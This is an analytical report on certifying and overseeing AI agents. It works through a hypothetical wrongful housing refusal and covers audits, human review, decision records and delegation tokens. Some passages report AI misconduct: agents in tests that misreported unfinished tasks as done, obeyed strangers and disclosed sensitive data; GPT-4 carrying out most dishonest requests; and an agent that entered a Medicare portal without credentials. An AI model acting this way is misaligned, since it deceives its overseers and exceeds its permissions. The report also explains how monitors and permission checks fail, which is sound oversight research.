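| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (originally due on 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally due on 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

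The last date matters most for the housing office. If it starts using the agent before December 2027 and the design does not change significantly, the duties won't bind it or the provider until August 2030. The postponement may not end the shortage of standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Until the rest are published, providers have to interpret most of the Act's general wording for themselves.

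### Guidance without a certificate

Three other documents are useful to an office but don't lead to a certificate for its decisions. The standard IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency in autonomous systems for different audiences, including users and accident investigators. An engineer could use it to require that an investigator be able to find out why the agent relied on last year's tax record. It does not address how often the filter errs or how much time the officer has.

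Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, decide which actions need human approval, and check that the approval remains effective. It also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. This guidance is closer to the housing officer's situation than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, but it is voluntary.

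The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risk, but Zeltser notes that it offers no direct route to certification. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents that emphasizes security and agents working together across systems. Better security would not necessarily have helped in the housing case, where the agent was not hacked and had permission to read the tax records.

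### Certifying the agent and the officer together

None of these schemes certifies the combined decision of an agent, a filter and a person. An alternative would be to certify meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person able to answer for them. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it a theoretical basis, drawing on the idea that people are responsible for an action only if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

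An examiner could test the first half of the requirement by planting invented applications in an ordinary day's work. Some would lead the agent to propose a refusal that breaks the rule about children. The examiner would count how many ended as final refusals, and cancel them before they took effect. Suppose the filter misses a share m of these refusals, and officers release a share r of those it blocks. The combined miss rate is then:

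m + (1 − m) × r

If the filter misses 2% of wrongful refusals and officers wrongly release 30% of those it blocks, about 31% go out. Halving the filter's miss rate leaves the total at about 31%, whereas halving the officers' release rate cuts it to about 17%. A certificate for the filter alone would therefore leave out the rate that affects the total more. If the filter and officers were tested together on 59 planted wrongful refusals and none went out, that would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the combined rate is below 5%. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones closely enough that officers couldn't spot them.

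For the second half, the examiner would ask who could answer for a refusal, and whether that person understood the agent and had the power to stop it. The certificate should also state its conditions, such as a maximum of fifteen blocked cases per officer per day. It would lapse when the office exceeded that limit, even if nobody had changed the software.

Liu and Xu caution that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that its scope is still too unclear for legislators to use it directly. Two examiners could certify quite different things under the same name, which is a good reason for the certificate to state the measured rate and the conditions instead of just the phrase. The test would also have to change with the agent's autonomy. For example, if officers only read a log after refusals take effect, the examiner would need to measure how many wrongful refusals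 they reverse before an eviction.

### Licensing the officer

Another option is to license the person, as countries do with pilots and doctors. Existing personal certificates for AI are mostly for other jobs. For example, PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* offers titles for people who audit or set up AI management systems, but not for caseworkers who review an agent's decisions.

European law has moved away from a personal standard. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to support staff in developing that understanding, and the European Union says explicitly that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

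To get a licence, an officer would have to show that she knows how the agent fails, which would help answer Loi and Spielkamp's objection that an official can't justify a decision she doesn't understand. Licensing would also create a professional forum in Bovens's sense, since a licensing board could question her and take the licence away. And she could refuse an unsafe workload by pointing to the board's rules, as a nurse or a pilot can.

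But the housing officer probably had the skills she needed. She was short of time, which an exam taken in a quiet room would not have shown. If she were the only one who needed a licence, she might also take the blame for a quota that her manager set.

Aviation deals with this by requiring airline pilots to have a qualification for the type of aircraft they fly as well as a licence, pass regular checks and work within limits on their hours. US rules for large aircraft also require the minimum crew to be sufficient for safe operation, given each member's workload. Approval of the aircraft therefore takes account of the crew, which none of the AI schemes above does for reviewers.

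The comparison has a weakness, because agents change faster than aircraft types. An officer who qualified on one version of the agent might face another a few weeks later that tends to make different mistakes. As agents become more autonomous, licensing whoever sets their permissions would also make more sense than licensing the person who sees the occasional blocked case.

### Who pays the auditor

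Even a well-designed scheme can fail if the auditor has reasons to be lenient. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor from firms that include Schellman, Sensiba and BSI. Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business may promise fast, easy audits, as happened with SOC 2, an older report on companies' security controls. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that depends on certification. Schellman says AIUC's team also helps clients find and fix gaps before the audit.

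Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they have an incentive to be strict because claims against certified agents would cost them money. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. If another insurer carries most of the risk, AIUC could gain more by issuing an additional certificate than by refusing it.

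In an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors chosen and paid by the industrial plants they inspected tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, even when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI auditors chosen and paid by those they audit have the same incentive, but these changes might have less effect on AI audits because judgments about an agent are harder to recheck than smokestack readings.

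The AI Act adopts part of this remedy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rules for notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider and its competitors and may not offer consultancy that compromises their judgment. They must also tell one another when they refuse or withdraw an approval, so a provider can't hide either from the next body it approaches. But providers still choose their notified body. For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors itself, which is closer to the Gujarat arrangement.

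### Liability, access and public registers

An auditor that has to pay for a wrong certificate has a reason to check carefully. In 2010, French regulators discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the implants, but had to act on signs of a problem. The court left their liability to national law. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. IEEE disclaims all liability for the use of its accountability criteria, even for negligence.

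Holding the auditor liable for false statements would not have helped the family in the housing example, because the certificate was accurate. Liability could even make certificates narrower, since auditors would have a reason to make fewer statements that might turn out to be false.

An auditor's findings also depend on access. Full access to a provider's code and data exposes trade secrets and personal files, so it makes sense to give auditors more access when the agent could do more harm. Documents may be enough to audit an agent that books meeting rooms. If an agent's decisions could cause a family to lose its home, the auditor should see the code and logs and run live tests. At the housing office, the most revealing record would have been when the officer opened and closed each case, but the provider may not have that record.

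Public registers let outsiders check a certificate without such access. The EU must publish a list of notified bodies and what each may assess, and the Cloud Security Alliance lets companies in its public registry display an AIUC-1 mark. A buyer learns little from a mark alone, so the entry should also give the scope, the model version, the test results and the expiry date. If the housing filter's entry had read "software tested on old applications; officers' decisions not tested", the city council could have seen before the launch what was missing.

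## What human approval, override and advance instruction add

People can influence an agent's decisions by setting rules before it acts, approving or overriding its proposals, or reversing the results. The housing office had an officer review refusals to make them safer, but she released one that the filter had correctly blocked. Whether human involvement reduces harm depends largely on what people know when they decide and how much time they have.

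### Tracking and tracing

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state the two conditions of meaningful human control more exactly:

- **Tracking.** The system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or works with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and of its possible effects.

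A system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would change the system's behaviour. The mercury in a thermometer rises with temperature but not humidity, so it tracks only temperature. The housing agent tracked the income on record, since it would have proposed a grant if last year's tax record had shown a lower figure. The mother's job loss mattered most, but it did not affect the agent's proposal.

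Baum and colleagues add that a system can track immediate reasons while ignoring more distant ones. For example, a self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian but ignore its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Distant reasons matter more as an agent chooses more steps for itself, and someone who approves one step at a time rarely gets to consider them.

As far as anyone could tell, the housing office also failed the tracing condition, which requires one person to understand both what the office owed to families and how the agent looked up income. The officer knew the office's obligations but not where the income figure came from, and the provider's engineers, who knew how the lookup worked, probably didn't know the obligations.

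### What the AI Act requires for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers similar ground. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
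- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

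These duties concern what overseers are able to do and set no minimum for how many errors they must catch. An officer who is fully aware of automation bias can still give in to it. Neither provision mentions the time a reviewer needs, although "support" might include it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To apply that standard, an office needs to know how much its reviewers reduce harm compared with using its filter alone.

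### What an officer adds to a filter

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful because they break a rule and 9,900 are sound. The filter misses 10% of the harmful proposals and blocks 5% of the sound ones. It therefore lets 10 harmful proposals through and sends the officer 585 cases: 90 violations and 495 false alarms. About 15% of her cases are violations, so she would be right about 85% of the time if she released everything unread.

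If she wrongly releases a third of the 90 violations, the number of harmful proposals that take effect rises from 10 to 40. But if she also releases four-fifths of the false alarms, she restores 396 sound proposals that the filter stopped.

| Arrangement | Harmful proposals that take effect | Sound proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 |
| Filter, with every block final | 10 | 495 |
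| Filter, and the officer described above | 40 | 99 |
| Filter, and an officer who releases 97% of all cases | 97 | 15 |

The officer restores 396 sound proposals but lets through 30 harmful ones, which does more good than harm if a harmful decision is less than about 13 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. When the filter stops a sound grant, a family goes without money it is entitled to, which can be as bad as a wrongful refusal, whereas stopping a sound refusal loses the office at most one payment. It therefore makes sense to let the officer release grants easily and to make refusals much harder to release.

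One way to do that is to require two officers to agree. If each independently releases a third of the violations, only 10 of the 90 get past both, and the total falls from 40 to 20. They also restore fewer sound proposals, about 317 instead of 396. Their mistakes probably won't be independent, though, because both see the same income figure.

Reading the proposals the filter allowed would be a poor use of the officer's time. Only about one in 940 of them is harmful, and she might well miss it after reading hundreds of sound ones.

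### How often people catch errors

An officer who catches two-thirds of violations may be better than most. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that flagged important events. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

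Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Anthropic tested manual approvals in Claude Code before replacing them with an automated check. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who had seen few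 requests and about 5% among those who had seen at least 50.

The testers added little to the automated check. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share of violations caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to read every request. If the housing officer caught violations at the testers' rate, she would release 78 of her 90, and 88 harmful proposals would take effect, nearly as many as with no filter.

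There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Anthropic developed the check, ran the comparison and benefits if customers trust the product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Clearly dangerous commands are also probably the easiest for software to recognise. The same check missed 81% of violations in the stress test of permitted and forbidden targets described earlier.

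Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

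Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is not a sign of carelessness. However, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or disabled requests about shell commands, which suggests that many found the requests a nuisance. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment, because examining one important change is a very different task from clicking through fifty routine ones.

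People are likely to add most when they have information that the filter lacks, for example from a call to an employer. If an officer has only the income figure that the filter used, there is little reason to expect her to do better.

### Choice and felt responsibility

Office managers might respond to such results by narrowing the reviewer's options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how that affects people's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble and had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action. The last flight ended in a crash whatever they chose.

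Participants with one available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to affect the outcome and less knowledgeable about the situation. They did not compensate by holding the drone's developer more responsible. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

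The participants were novices in a simulation, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, the results suggest that designers can remove bad options without making reviewers feel like bystanders, as long as a real choice remains. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, where a designer adds a useless alternative so that the reviewer appears to decide. The housing officer formally had a choice between releasing a blocked refusal and making a new decision, but with forty cases to clear, the second may have seemed barely possible.

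### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people often blame the human reviewer, even if the reviewer barely controlled the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. This can happen by accident or by design.

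One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

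Her article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers. The case shows that an operator who is partly at fault can still take far more than a fair share of the blame.

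The same pattern can occur in offices and hospitals that use AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a dangerous medicine, and people blame the nurse who now has the job of checking its advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a lender's AI agent that froze customers' accounts with the approval of someone who reviewed 300 proposals a day. The book argues that those approvals are evidence of a badly designed review, and that the lender remains accountable for the accounts. The agent had based its proposals on an inference about the customers, so the remedy is to stop it from using that inference rather than to rely on a reviewer to catch the resulting proposals. For the housing office, this would mean a rule against using old tax records as proof of income.

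### What makes a reviewer fairly answerable

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a demand on a reviewer is fair. People's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes time, information and tools as well as skill. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on software's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it well.

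| What a reviewer needs | What the housing officer had | What would have made her fairly answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to release a refusal or make a new decision | Power also to leave a case open or pause the agent, without a penalty for missing the quota |
| Time | At most twelve minutes per case | A daily limit based on how long a proper check takes |
| Information | The proposed refusal and an income figure | The source and date of the figure, and the rule that the refusal broke |

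Accident investigators sometimes use a "substitution test", in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, changing the job will do more good than punishing the person. About 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so it would be odd to blame just one of them. The housing office could apply the test by giving the same forty cases to other officers under the same conditions.

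The officer may still be partly at fault. If she could open each file with one click but never opened any, her workload only partly explains what happened. But a reviewer's signature alone isn't evidence that she had a fair chance to prevent the harm. Somebody has to check that she had the authority, time and information to prevent it, preferably before anyone is evicted.

Even a well-supported officer can answer for only a small part of what a highly autonomous agent does. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight. In systemic oversight, specialists look for problems across many cases and can redesign the system. Gaube and colleagues also add a compliance layer for people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

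### Rules beforehand and inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues develop this approach further under the name "anticipatory oversight". The person in charge, whom they call the principal, sets written conditions for the agent and later checks its conduct against them. For the housing office, the principal might be the director. Her instructions, or "normative agenda", would cover four things:

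- **Purposes.** The agent should help eligible families stay housed, and this takes priority over closing cases quickly.
- **Limits on authority.** It may read income records, but may not treat a record more than three months old as current.
- **Considerations.** When a rule doesn't settle a case, the agent should take into account that a wrongful refusal is harder to undo than a wrongful grant.
- **Referral conditions.** It must hand a case to an officer if the applicant reports a recent job loss, or if refusals in a district suddenly rise.

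The last item shows that anticipatory oversight still involves review. The instructions specify in advance which cases a person will see and the reason for looking at each one. After each period of work, the director revises the instructions to address what she found. For example, if refusals fall heavily on families with irregular work, she might add a rule for averaging their income.

Baum and colleagues require the technology supporting this cycle to represent reasons and exceptions rather than just a flat list of rules, put changes into effect before the next inspection, and keep records that people can realistically read. Even an accurate log would fail the last requirement if it had a million entries.

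People can also misuse an agent through the instructions they write. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people play a game in which they privately saw die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported ten rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing exact rules, choosing example data to train it, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

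| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules | about 75% |
| Chose training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. This suggests that people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without asking for it explicitly. The stakes were a few cents, and a housing director has more to lose than a paid participant. But a manager who tells an agent to "reduce unnecessary grants" has much the same deniability as a participant who turns a dial towards profit. Specific limits on authority are useful partly because a manager who wants wrongful refusals would have to put that in writing.

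In a later experiment where people wrote their requests in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for complying. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

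The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Prohibitions reduced the cheating, and worked best when they named the specific dishonest act. If the pattern persists, an office that replaces clerks with an agent loses people who might have refused a bad order. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore review the director's instructions before they go to the agent.

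### Answerability without fault

Suppose the director writes sensible rules and inspects the results every week. The agent then misreads a rare form of foster-care payment as salary and refuses a family. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake, so it may seem that nobody has to answer for it.

Baum and colleagues argue that the director owes the family an account, even if she did nothing wrong, because her role obliges her to guard against wrongful refusals and she accepted that obligation before this one occurred. They call this "strict moral answerability", borrowing "strict" from offences where the law doesn't require intention or negligence.

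The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for an act only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The director had no such opportunity on Monday, since she didn't know about the foster-care payment. Baum and colleagues reply, following Kiener's earlier work, that she had an opportunity beforehand. She could take precautions against wrongful refusals in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against such refusals.

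The director can be answerable in this sense without deserving blame. She may be able to justify her rules, or admit they had a gap and show why she couldn't have known about it. If she can do neither, blame may be appropriate. The family can demand an answer from her even if no engineer can reconstruct why the agent misread the payment.

The argument identifies the director as someone who must respond, and the family lacked such a person. This is accountability in Bovens's sense only if a forum can judge her answer and impose consequences. The argument also leaves open who pays compensation. If the public ignores the difference between answering and being at fault, the director could become the next moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may constrain the rules a principal can write, so other people will have caused some of the gaps in hers.

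### Four ways anticipatory oversight can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures according to where in the cycle they occur. The examples below apply them to the housing office.

| Failure | Example | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** the instructions are incomplete or unsuitable | Nobody has written that old tax records don't count as current income | The director |
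| **Translation:** the system doesn't put the instructions into a form the agent can use | The software turns "current income" into "the income field is not empty" | The provider |
| **Compliance:** the agent doesn't follow the instructions | The agent has the correct rule but uses the old record anyway | The provider |
| **Inspection:** nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the instructions | Weekly logs arrive and nobody reads them | The director, or the provider if the logs are unreadable |

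Any of these failures could cause the same wrongful refusal, but each needs a different repair. Rewriting the rule would not help if the software had mistranslated it. To find out which failure occurred, an investigator needs the director's original instructions, the version the software used and the record of what the agent did.

The officer's mistake is harder to classify as a specification failure, because the filter had the right rule and referred the case correctly before the officer made the wrong decision. It could still count as one, since the office's rules sent officers more cases than they could handle. But even good referral conditions only bring a case to someone's attention, so anticipatory oversight also depends on reviewers who have the authority, time and information to decide well.

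Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can apply to an institution or to several people sharing oversight. Most offices share oversight this way, including this one, where a director writes the rules and officers handle the referrals.

### The illusion of control

One objection to anticipatory oversight is that it produces documents that look like control whether or not anyone is in control. The director could adopt a template, sign a weekly inspection form and show both to the council while the agent carried on as before. This might be worse than no oversight, because the paperwork would reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions.

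Baum and colleagues accept that their approach can't prevent this, but reply that it makes the pretence easier to detect. It is possible to tell an agenda that gives reasons and exceptions from a compliance checklist, and an inspection that examines patterns across cases from mere record-keeping. The director also remains answerable for harm even if she completed every form.

This is a fairly modest reply, since somebody still has to look for the difference, but an outsider can test tracking. An examiner could change one instruction in a test copy of the system, for example by shortening the age limit for income records from three months to one, and see whether the agent's decisions change as they should. This would expose instructions that have no effect on the agent. The examiner could also plant a pattern of wrongful refusals in the logs and see whether anyone notices it at the next inspection,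 which would expose inspections that nobody really carries out.

Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents fully meet their requirements. They point to tests in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They recommend postponing the launch of a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that the technology can't support.

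## Records that show who decided what

After the eviction, the family's lawyer asks the housing office how it decided to refuse the payment. The office has a copy of the refusal letter, and the officer remembers an income figure above the limit. That isn't enough to tell whether the director's instructions were incomplete, the software mistranslated them, the agent failed to follow them or the officer had no time to read the file. To find out, an investigator needs a decision record, a stored account of who or what proposed, checked, approved and carried out an action, and on what information.

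### The record of one refusal

A full record of the refusal might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent model 4.1, filter rules 2.3 | Whether the auditing firm tested the same software |
| Instructions | Director's text of 3 March: assess eligibility using income and tenancy records | Whether anyone had ruled out old tax records |
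| Data seen | Application mentioning a lost job, last year's tax record, no payslip | Whether the agent had read about the job loss |
| Proposal | Refuse, income above limit | What the agent wanted to do |
| Filter result | Blocked: child in household, no proof of current income | Whether the filter worked |
| Shown to the officer | The proposed refusal and the income figure | What she could have noticed |
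| Time on screen | 10:41:05 to 10:41:43, case 23 of 40 that day | Whether she could have checked the file |
| Approval | Released by the officer, no reason entered | Who let the refusal through |
| Act | Refusal letter sent at 10:42 | When the family's time to appeal began |

If the office's record had lacked the two rows on what the officer saw and for how long, it would still have shown that a filter blocked a wrongful refusal and that a named official released it. That would be accurate, but it would make her look like the whole cause. Those two rows show that her screen left out the date of the income figure and the rule that the refusal broke, and that she spent 38 seconds on the case. Viewing time can prove that an officer had too little time to read a long file, but it can't prove that she read it.

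The office also has to keep a copy of the data the agent received, because a link to the family's file would show the file as it stands on the day of the investigation, perhaps including a payslip that arrived later. No single organisation holds every field. The provider knows the exact model version, the office knows what appeared on the officer's screen, and the tax authority knows which record it released. Their entries need a shared case number and synchronised clocks so that investigators can match them and put them in order.

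### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator could discover why it made a wrong decision. This works for a filter with explicit rules, because the record can include the rule and the facts that triggered it. The internal states of a language model used as a judge are large arrays of numbers, and storing them would not give an investigator a readable reason.

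Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. They note that a robot that consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this principle. The box must hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so that an investigator has someone to contact.

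Some choices in the draft suit robots better than offices. The field for the robot's decision and its reason is optional. When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. This is usually enough after a crash, because the problem is obvious at once, but the housing office's mistake became obvious only after five weeks.

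In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested a black box by staging an accident with volunteers, as reported in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. "Paul", a warehouse worker in a powered suit, scuffled with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept lifting boxes alone, and one fell on his face. Two investigators who knew nothing of the script interviewed the participants and read the black box's data.

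The investigators determined the cause of the second accident with high confidence. Every reading had dropped to zero at the moment of the fall, which showed that the suit had lost power. The data also showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike. The investigators had low confidence in that finding because a fault had kept the box from recording the sensors that detect the wearer's muscle activity. Like the missing rows about the officer's screen, the missing data concerned what the human was doing.

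The box also couldn't have shown them that a manager had advised Paul to stop work, or that he had broken company rules by not waiting for a replacement supervisor. They learned this from interviews. One staged accident is weak evidence for the value of black boxes in general, but it shows fairly well how a recorder and witnesses each provide information the other lacks.

### Identifiers for agents

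Unlike a recorder attached to one robot, a log of AI agents' actions has to identify which agent acted, because an office may run fifty copies of the same agent and outside services may deal with thousands. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. An "agent card" attached to the identifier would hold further details about the agent or its underlying system.

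*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) argues for giving each running copy, or instance, its own identifier, because user accounts can't distinguish between copies run by the same user. If an outsider had hijacked one of the fifty copies, an investigator would need to know whether that copy handled the mother's case. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let a service act against only the agent causing harm, as an operating system can restrict a single process. It also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

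An identifier can prove which agent acted only if it is protected against forgery, and even then it doesn't show that anyone authorised the action. It also works only if the agent presents it. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had no account or password there, so it probably wouldn't have presented an identifier.

### Signed delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to show on whose authority an agent acts. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the widely used protocols that let someone sign in to one service with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. The scheme uses three digital tokens:

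- **A user token** identifies the person who delegates the task.
- **An agent token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token**, which the person signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

The housing office's director would sign in with an identity provider, register the agent and sign a token that lets it read income records until the end of the year. When the agent asked the tax authority for a record, the authority's software would check the token's signature, scope and expiry date before releasing anything. The authority could confirm that the request came from an AI agent acting for the director and that she had permitted this kind of request.

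The agent token can also prevent mistakes. South and colleagues describe an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video, but the agent can only read text. It makes its diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If its token had included this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

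A person can sign a permission without understanding its consequences. The director's token would prove that she let the agent read tax records, but not that she had thought about what the agent might do when the newest record was a year old. South and colleagues suggest that people write permissions in ordinary language, have a language model translate them into exact rules, and then approve the result. They acknowledge that people may miss subtle errors in the translation, and that frequent approval requests lead to "prompt fatigue", where users grant permissions without reading them.

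Their distinction between limits on resources and limits on tasks explains why even valid delegation tokens would not have prevented the family from being wrongly refused. Software can reliably enforce "may read tax records" because it can identify the records and either allow or block access to them. "May not treat last year's income as current" limits what the agent does with a record it is allowed to read, and the tax authority has no way to check that.

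Signed delegation also reduces privacy, because an identity provider that handles each sign-in can see which services an agent contacts and build a profile of the person it acts for. Credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs would lessen this problem, though South and colleagues say they take more work to deploy on a large scale.

### Tamper-evident logs

The office and the provider both have an interest in what the office's record shows, so an investigator needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. The draft standard for the ethical black box uses a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from each record. This would catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because someone who altered the record could compute a new checksum.

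He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, describe a stronger arrangement, in which each entry depends on the one before it:

Cₜ = ⟨iₜ, Jₜ, Eₜ, aₜ, H(cₜ), H(Cₜ₋₁)⟩

- **iₜ** is the action that the agent proposed at step t, and **Jₜ** is the justification it gave.
- **Eₜ** is the result of the check, and **aₜ** is the action that the system carried out, if any.
- **cₜ** is a snapshot of the information used in the check.
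- **H** is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code.
- **H(Cₜ₋₁)** is the code of the previous entry.

Suppose the office adds the officer's viewing time to each entry, and a manager later changes 38 seconds to eight minutes. The altered entry's code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, the manager would have to recompute every later entry. The office can guard against this by sending the latest code every evening to an outsider, such as the council's auditor. The auditor needs only the code, not any family's data. Each entry also holds only a code for the snapshot, so the office must keep the snapshot itself somewhere safe.

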